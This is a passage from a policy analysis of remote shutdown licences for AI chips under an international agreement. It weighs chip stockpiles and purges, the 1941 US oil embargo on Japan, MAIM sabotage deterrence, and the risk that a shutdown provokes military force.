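Stored chips lose much of their value, though. If new chips double in speed every two years, a chip that has spent three years in a warehouse is about a third as fast as a new one. The state would need around 1.7 million stored chips to match 600,000 new ones. It would also need spare parts, and technicians who could quickly install the stored chips in the licensed chips' racks.

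The cheapest stockpile is the chips a state already has. Every AI chip in China today works without a foreign licence. At the earlier figure of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, the 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips that Nanos and colleagues describe would be about 1.5 million H100s. The true number is probably lower because newer chips draw more power, but each also does more work. If an agreement introduced licensed chips in the 2030s, a suspicious government could store its old chips instead of scrapping them. Negotiators could ask for their destruction, but that could make the shutdown clause look more threatening.

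### When a purge is worth its cost

The cost of a purge depends on why a state carries it out. A state that makes its own chips to build up its industry has already decided to bear the expense, so escaping the shutdown threat is an extra benefit. In the example, the threat then fades after three years, even if the homemade chips are poor, as long as leaving is still worth an extra 6. But a state with much less compute might gain less by leaving.

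A state that purges its controllable chips only to be able to leave the agreement must account for the compute it gives up. Suppose its fleet's value of 15 represents five years of use, and domestically made chips replace only part of the retired compute. The fleet shrinks for five years and then stays at its new size. The table adds the losses during those five years to those during the next five, when the state is free to leave.

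| Share of retiring compute that home-made chips replace | Fleet after five years | Loss during the purge | Loss over the next five years | Total cost | Worth it for a gain of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 75% | 75 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 | Barely |
| 50% | 50 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 11.3 | No |
| 25% | 25 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 16.9 | No |

The break-even point is about 73 percent. The table leaves out the extra cost of domestically made chips and doesn't discount a gain that is five years away, so a real government's break-even point would be higher.

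It also assumes that the fleet would otherwise have stayed the same size. If a state started with 100 units of compute and licensed purchases doubled that every year, it would have 800 after three years. If it spent those years only replacing old chips, it would still have 100, an eighth of what it could have had.

Rhodium Group's forecasts compare the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies by 2030 under two scenarios. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute through big American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales.

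| | American lead with rented access | American lead with strict controls | Share of compute China would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expands its own chip production successfully | 3 times | 5 times | 40% |
| China's production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | 71% |

The last column assumes that the American total is the same in both scenarios. Since the United States could cut off the rented compute, these losses roughly measure what China would give up by refusing compute that a foreign government controls. China would keep 60 percent of its compute in the better case and 29 percent in the worse one. Both are below the 73 percent in the example, so a purge would probably not be worthwhile before 2030 if its only purpose were to escape a shutdown threat. It might be worthwhile if it also built a national chip industry.

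An agreement that capped compute would make it easier for a state to strip out its controllable chips. If no member could expand its fleet, the state's domestic factories would only need to supply replacements, and the state would not sacrifice any growth by relying on them. A cap would therefore weaken the shutdown threat, which is a problem for negotiators who want both.

The other parties would see a purge coming, and their leverage would shrink every year. In the 75 percent case, the state would have 60 licensed units and 30 home-made ones after two years, so a shutdown would remove two thirds of its compute. After four years it would have 20 licensed units and 60 home-made ones, and a shutdown would remove only a quarter. Key-holders who thought the state was preparing to leave would therefore have a reason to act early. That might be unjust if the government was only supporting its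 chip makers, and a government that was preparing to leave would see its suspicions of the key-holders confirmed.

### A switch that both sides agreed to

Reactions to a supplier's switch are weak evidence of how states would treat a switch set up by treaty. The Chinese regulator complained about a hidden function that a foreign company might have built in and a foreign government might control. A treaty switch would be public, both sides would inspect it, and each could stop the other's chips. In its blog post, NVIDIA objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", a phrase that would not describe a switch the user's own government had negotiated.

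NVIDIA's security objection still applies no matter who agreed to the switch, because a switch creates a weakness that criminals or spies could exploit. Dividing the keys among several governments would reduce this danger but not remove it.

The larger difference between a treaty and an American supplier's switch is that a treaty could require locks on every new AI chip, wherever it was made. China can avoid the supplier's switch by buying from Huawei, but under such a treaty Huawei's chips would need licences too. Openly making unlocked chips would break the agreement, and a factory making them secretly would, for now, be too large to hide.

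A strong chip industry would still help a state after it left. Suppose its factories can make 20 units of compute a year. Three years of ordinary replacement would be enough to end the deterrent from a supplier's switch. Under a treaty that covered all chips, leaving would stop all 100 units, and the factories would need five years to rebuild the fleet with unlocked chips. The state would have half its former compute on average over those years, so it would lose 7.5, more than the extra 6 it would gain by leaving. The threat would fail only if the state could rebuild in less than four years. Old chips in storage could fill some of the gap, and factories that expanded quickly would shorten it.

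It would be much harder to get a government to sign an agreement that required a remote shutdown function in its own chips. Chinese officials would have to accept in Chinese chips a function they have publicly treated as a threat in foreign ones. They might do so in return for the same power over American chips, but no state has ever accepted such an exchange. Beijing's experience with American chip rules also gives it little reason to expect that Washington would use the function only for agreed purposes.

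Farrell and Newman's account of Europe gives more reason to think consent can last. European governments put up with American pressure through the financial system because they shared many of its aims and gained more than they lost. Farrell and Newman quote a 2016 French parliamentary report, which warned that this acceptance depended on the United States not abusing its position. Two years later, Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran over its allies' objections, and European officials began looking for ways to pay Iran without American banks.

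## Whether a state facing shutdown would use force

Replacing controllable chips takes years, so a government that expected to lose its licences within months could not wait for new factories. Critics of shutdown clauses fear that it would fight instead. No state has ever lost its computing power in this way, so people most often cite Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, after the United States cut off Japan's oil in July.

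### How an asset freeze became an oil embargo

By the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years and had allied itself with Nazi Germany. It imported 90 percent of its oil, and at least three quarters of those imports came from the United States, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The only other convenient producer that could meet its needs was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

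After its talks with the Dutch collapsed on 18 June, Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, partly to threaten the Dutch into selling it oil. The United States responded by cutting off American oil, which took Tokyo completely by surprise, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar history written from the Japanese side. Yet records described by the Japanese archive JACAR show that Washington had warned Japan's ambassador on 24 July. Japan's attempt to escape its dependence on American oil had helped to bring on the cut-off. Similarly, a state that began removing its licensed chips might bring on a shutdown.

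The United States imposed the embargo by withholding licences. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japanese importers then needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to release the dollars for any purchase. Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing. He described the order as a "noose around Japan's neck" that he would "jerk now and then", and he thought that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury, who had wanted harsher sanctions for years, approved nothing. Roosevelt discovered in August that all shipments had stopped, and he let the embargo stand. Britain and the Netherlands had seized Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade.

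Officials could impose a full embargo by declining to sign, without anyone ordering one. Similarly, if the people handling renewals wanted to shut down a state's chips, they could do so by withholding renewals, even if the key-holders wanted only to slow the chips.

Operating licences would protect a state slightly better than Japan's oil licences did, because a chip that has already received its licence keeps running until the allowance runs out. Before the freeze, the State Department had licensed about 22 million barrels of crude oil for Japan, more than Japan had bought from the United States in any year of its war in China. Once Japan could not get permission to pay for the oil, it could not obtain whatever had not yet been shipped.

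### How the shrinking stock set a deadline

Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and for much less if it fought a major campaign. On 6 September the head of its planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, warned that the stock would "reach bottom" by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use.

On 30 October Suzuki presented an oil budget for a war beginning in December. Japan would start with 8.4 million tons and add whatever it could extract from captured oilfields. The consumption in the last column below is calculated from his other figures.

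| Year of war | Oil from captured fields (million tons) | Stock at end of year (million tons) | Implied consumption (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.7 |
| Second | 2.6 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
| Third | 5.3 | 0.7 | 4.75 |

Without the captured oil, Japan would have had 1.7 million tons left after a year and would have run out about four months later. Even with the captured oil, the plan had almost no margin. Suzuki also warned that if Japan waited until March to start the war, it would run short by the middle of the second year.

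Military planners had other reasons to hurry. They thought delay helped the Americans, who were rearming, and they wanted most of the southern campaign finished by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked. On 24 September the army and navy chiefs demanded a decision by 15 October. After a change of government, an imperial conference on 5 November set the start of the war for early December unless negotiations succeeded first. That month Prime Minister Hideki Tojo told the country's leaders that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it "just sat tight".

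### What historians dispute

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended the full embargo. 안 (2024), in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지*, summarises the two best-known accounts, and in both, he did not intend it. Irvine Anderson blamed a "bureaucratic tangle" for the embargo, and Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson for acting on his own authority.

Marc Trachtenberg rejects both accounts in an exchange with Dan Reiter and others (McAllister, Trachtenberg et al. 2013, *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War*). He argues that Roosevelt controlled the policy, understood that it would probably lead to war with Japan, and wanted a way into the war against Germany. Reiter thinks Roosevelt was trying to deter Japan. If Trachtenberg is right, the embargo is not an example of failed deterrence that can be applied to chips, though it would still show how a desperate government may react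 to losing a vital supply.

Historians also differ on how much the embargo mattered. Record believes it "provoked rather than cowed" Japan, but he calls Japanese aggression the root cause and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. Japan's army had been calling for an invasion of British Malaya since early that year. But Japan had no plan for fighting Britain, the United States and the Netherlands together until the embargo, and its army and navy had agreed on one by mid-August. The embargo probably did more to determine the war's timing and scale than to create Japan's ambition to expand.

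Meierding (2021) argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* that countries do not launch major wars to acquire oil, because the oil is not worth the burdens of invasion, occupation and foreign retaliation. If so, Japan's 1941 attack after the US oil embargo is an unusual case and a poor basis for predicting how most states would respond to losing a resource.

Key-holders may learn most from the Americans' misjudgements. In a 1941 memorandum, State Department officials reasoned that the war in China and the German invasion of the Soviet Union made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by promptly attacking the Dutch East Indies. Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. He was right about the disaster, but Japan's leaders chose war over the slow loss of their power.

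### What a chip shutdown would share with 1941

Like Japan in 1941, a state that lost its chips would depend on a few foreign suppliers and might distrust their promises. The United States demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from China and Indochina before trade could resume. Record points out that nothing would have stopped Washington from then demanding that Japan also give up Manchuria, Korea and Formosa. Key-holders would be asking for much less if they asked a state only to return to an agreement it had once accepted, but adding new demands would bring them closer to the American position in 1941.

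Oil differs from computing power in that an army can capture it. Japan expected to get 850,000 tons of oil from the conquered fields in the first year. A state that seized an advanced chip factory would still need foreign machines, memory and spare parts to run it. It could deny the factory to its rivals but would struggle to replace its own chips that way.

Japan's ships and aircraft also needed oil, so its leaders believed they had to fight soon or lose the ability to fight at all. Losing AI chips would have that effect only on armed forces that depended on them. A new licence could also restart the chips, whereas Japan could not recover the oil it burned each day.

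The timing would also differ. Japan attacked 19 weeks after the freeze. On that timetable, a state whose chips ran on 30-day licences would see them all stop about 15 weeks before it was ready to attack. After that, it would lose no more licensed compute by waiting, and it might gain if new factories or smugglers could supply unlocked chips. A rival's progress sets the more worrying deadline, because a state might feel that it had to act before the key-holder built a decisive AI system, though it would not know when that would be.

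### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some states might use force against AI projects even without a shutdown clause. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence proposed by Hendrycks and his co-authors in 2025, relies on threats of sabotage, from secretly degrading a training run to bombing data centers. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney restates the argument from China's point of view, saying that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field).

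*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals would strike as soon as a project looked like an imminent threat, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteurs could stay anonymous, because the risk of sabotage could deter a project regardless of who would carry it out.

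One objection is that governments may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Jason Ross Arnold adds that a sudden jump in AI capability could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They also want states to inspect one another's data centers and check where chips are, to reduce the uncertainty. This is a fair reply about the race, but preparing attacks in advance also lets governments act more quickly on a false report.

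Critics also say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. MIRI objects to using fully automated AI research as the line because rivals might have little time left to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They add that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

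The hardest problem may be the pressure to strike early, because a state that waits may find that its rival has moved its chips into protected sites or has already succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They propose that states follow an escalation ladder that starts with minor sabotage, and that they limit how heavily they protect data centers from attack. These measures could calm a rival that expects several chances to interfere, but they would help less if it thinks it will have only one.

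Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a determined state towards safer methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. A shutdown clause partly avoids the objection, because a state would keep its permitted computing if it stayed in the agreement but lose both permitted and forbidden work if it left.

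### Whether a switch replaces these threats or adds to them

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements, in which states can detect and stop violations. A treaty switch would fit that purpose well, since it is milder than sabotage and easier to reverse. But states would probably keep their plans for sabotage, because a switch could not stop unlicensed chips.

The ability to shut down chips remotely would also create a new reason for war, since a state whose chips were disabled might retaliate. If a shutdown stopped banks and power companies from operating, it could look much like the cyberattacks that American generals have warned about.

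Whether the switch makes force more or less likely depends on what rivals would do without one. Suppose that, without a switch, a state has a 20 percent chance of leaving an agreement in order to race, and its rivals would attack in half of those cases, so the chance of force is 10 percent. Suppose a switch cuts the chance of leaving to 5 percent but adds a 10 percent chance of a shutdown over some other dispute. If the state answers a quarter of all shutdowns with force, the chance of force falls to just under 4 percent.

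But if rivals would attack only one racing state in ten, the chance of force is 2 percent without the switch and nearly double that with it. The chance is the same with or without the switch if rivals would attack a little under one racing state in five. The case for a switch is therefore strong for people who expect states to bomb dangerous AI projects, but weaker for people who expect states to tolerate them, since the switch would then be more likely to raise the risk of force.

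### What an attack on data centers would gain

Bombing a rival's data centers would not restart a state's own chips, but it might keep the rival from pulling further ahead. A quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese compute suggests that the delay would be fairly short. The model works in four steps:

1. It sets the amount of computing that a country needs to train a particular advanced AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
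2. It forecasts how much compute each country will have. China's share of the world total falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack.
3. It estimates how quickly algorithms improve, with more compute leading to faster improvement.
4. It removes some of the compute and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

The model also assumes that the country keeps building data centers on its original schedule, whatever the cost.

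| Attack | Delay |
|---|---|
| One strike on 50 to 90 percent of existing compute | Very small, because new chips soon replace the losses |
| One strike on chip factories | Nearly ten times as long at its peak, but far shorter if the strike comes late |
| One strike on both | Little longer at its peak, but still effective at a later stage |
| A strike on both, then destruction of 90 percent of new compute every month | The longest |

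The delays range from about one to five years, but none is longer than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar rule of thumb, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If a country lost 90 percent of its compute and the remainder grew at its old rate, the country would fall behind by about that much.

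The delays are short partly because a government can concentrate its surviving chips. In the model, it gives nine tenths of them to its leading AI company, which uses them only for research. That nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and factories. After a lighter attack on factories alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

A state whose chips had been shut down would have little to gain from a retaliatory strike. It would have to hit several dozen well-defended sites, and an attack on the United States would be almost infeasible for China. If the state needed five years to rebuild its own compute and the strike delayed its rival by three, the rival would still recover two years sooner. The state would also have invited a counterattack.

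A government might also attack to make the key-holders negotiate. Japan's leaders, who did not expect to conquer the United States, hoped that a long and bloody campaign across the Pacific islands would exhaust the Americans' will to fight. A state could similarly hit a few data centers and offer to stop once its licences were restored. The model measures only delay, so it leaves out this pressure to negotiate.

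In the model, a shutdown can also backfire on the key-holders by provoking the whole population while slightly helping the project they want to stop. Suppose a state has 100 units of compute, 80 of them on licensed chips, and its leading AI project uses 15. If the key-holders shut down the 80 units and the government gives the project nine tenths of the remaining 20, the project has 18 units, 3 more than before. Everyone else in the country has 2 units instead of 85.

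If nearly all chips needed licences, a shutdown would be much more effective than a single strike, because it would also stop replacement chips from working. In the model, only repeated bombing has a comparable effect.

### Fear of falling behind for good

A government might also use force because it feared what its rival would do with a large lead in AI. In the worst case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling," a country uses overwhelming AI power to threaten another's survival. A government that expected this might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

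A frightened government might still hold back if it doubted that AI could make nuclear retaliation bearable for its rival, or if it expected to catch up. A shutdown could end its hope of catching up by idling its chips, but this depends on what the key-holders do with their own chips. If they keep to the agreement's limits, the state loses computing power but the frontier of AI does not move far ahead of it, so it could tolerate the shutdown. If they race ahead after shutting down its data centers, it has good reason to fear permanent inferiority and could see the shutdown as the start of an attack.

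Patell and Guest call measures that would make trampling very difficult or impossible "foreclosure guarantees". Chips that kept the key-holders within the agreed limits, even during a shutdown, might be a partial guarantee of this kind. The United States showed similar restraint at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

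The restraint would have to cover companies as well as governments. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A state that had just lost its compute would probably see a new model from a company in the key-holder's country the same way.

### When force becomes more likely

The clearest sign that a state facing shutdown might use force is that its military runs on licensed chips. As the earlier discussion of the commitment problem showed, a state has reason to fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose two equally strong states each have a 50 percent chance of winning, their chances depend only on their relative strength, and war would cost each side a tenth of what is at stake. A shutdown would then have to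 remove more than 57 percent of one state's military strength to give it a reason to fight. If war cost each side a twentieth, the threshold would be 33 percent. If it cost each side a quarter, as a war between nuclear powers easily could, even losing all its military strength would not give the state a reason to fight.

Those figures apply when the state expects its chips to stay off. A government that could install unlocked chips within a year or two has a good reason to wait, since its position will improve. One that has no chip industry, no stockpile and no friendly supplier may decide it will never again be as strong as it is now. But its weakness may limit what it can do, and a small country in that position would be more likely to seek a powerful ally than to attack a key-holder.

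Who holds the keys matters because a state has to guess what will follow the shutdown. If an international agency stopped the chips under a rule the state had agreed to, the state's leaders could expect to get the licences back once they complied. They would be much less confident of that if the shutdown came from a rival that was already pressing them over territory, as the United States was pressing Japan in 1941.

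The most dangerous case would be a strong regional power whose forces depend on licensed chips that it cannot replace and that its main enemy can shut down. Nuclear-armed states would have more to lose from open war and would probably turn first to cyberattacks, blockades or secret sabotage. Negotiators could reduce the danger in both cases by exempting the chips that existing military systems need, but inspectors would then have to make sure nobody used the exempt chips to develop new AI.
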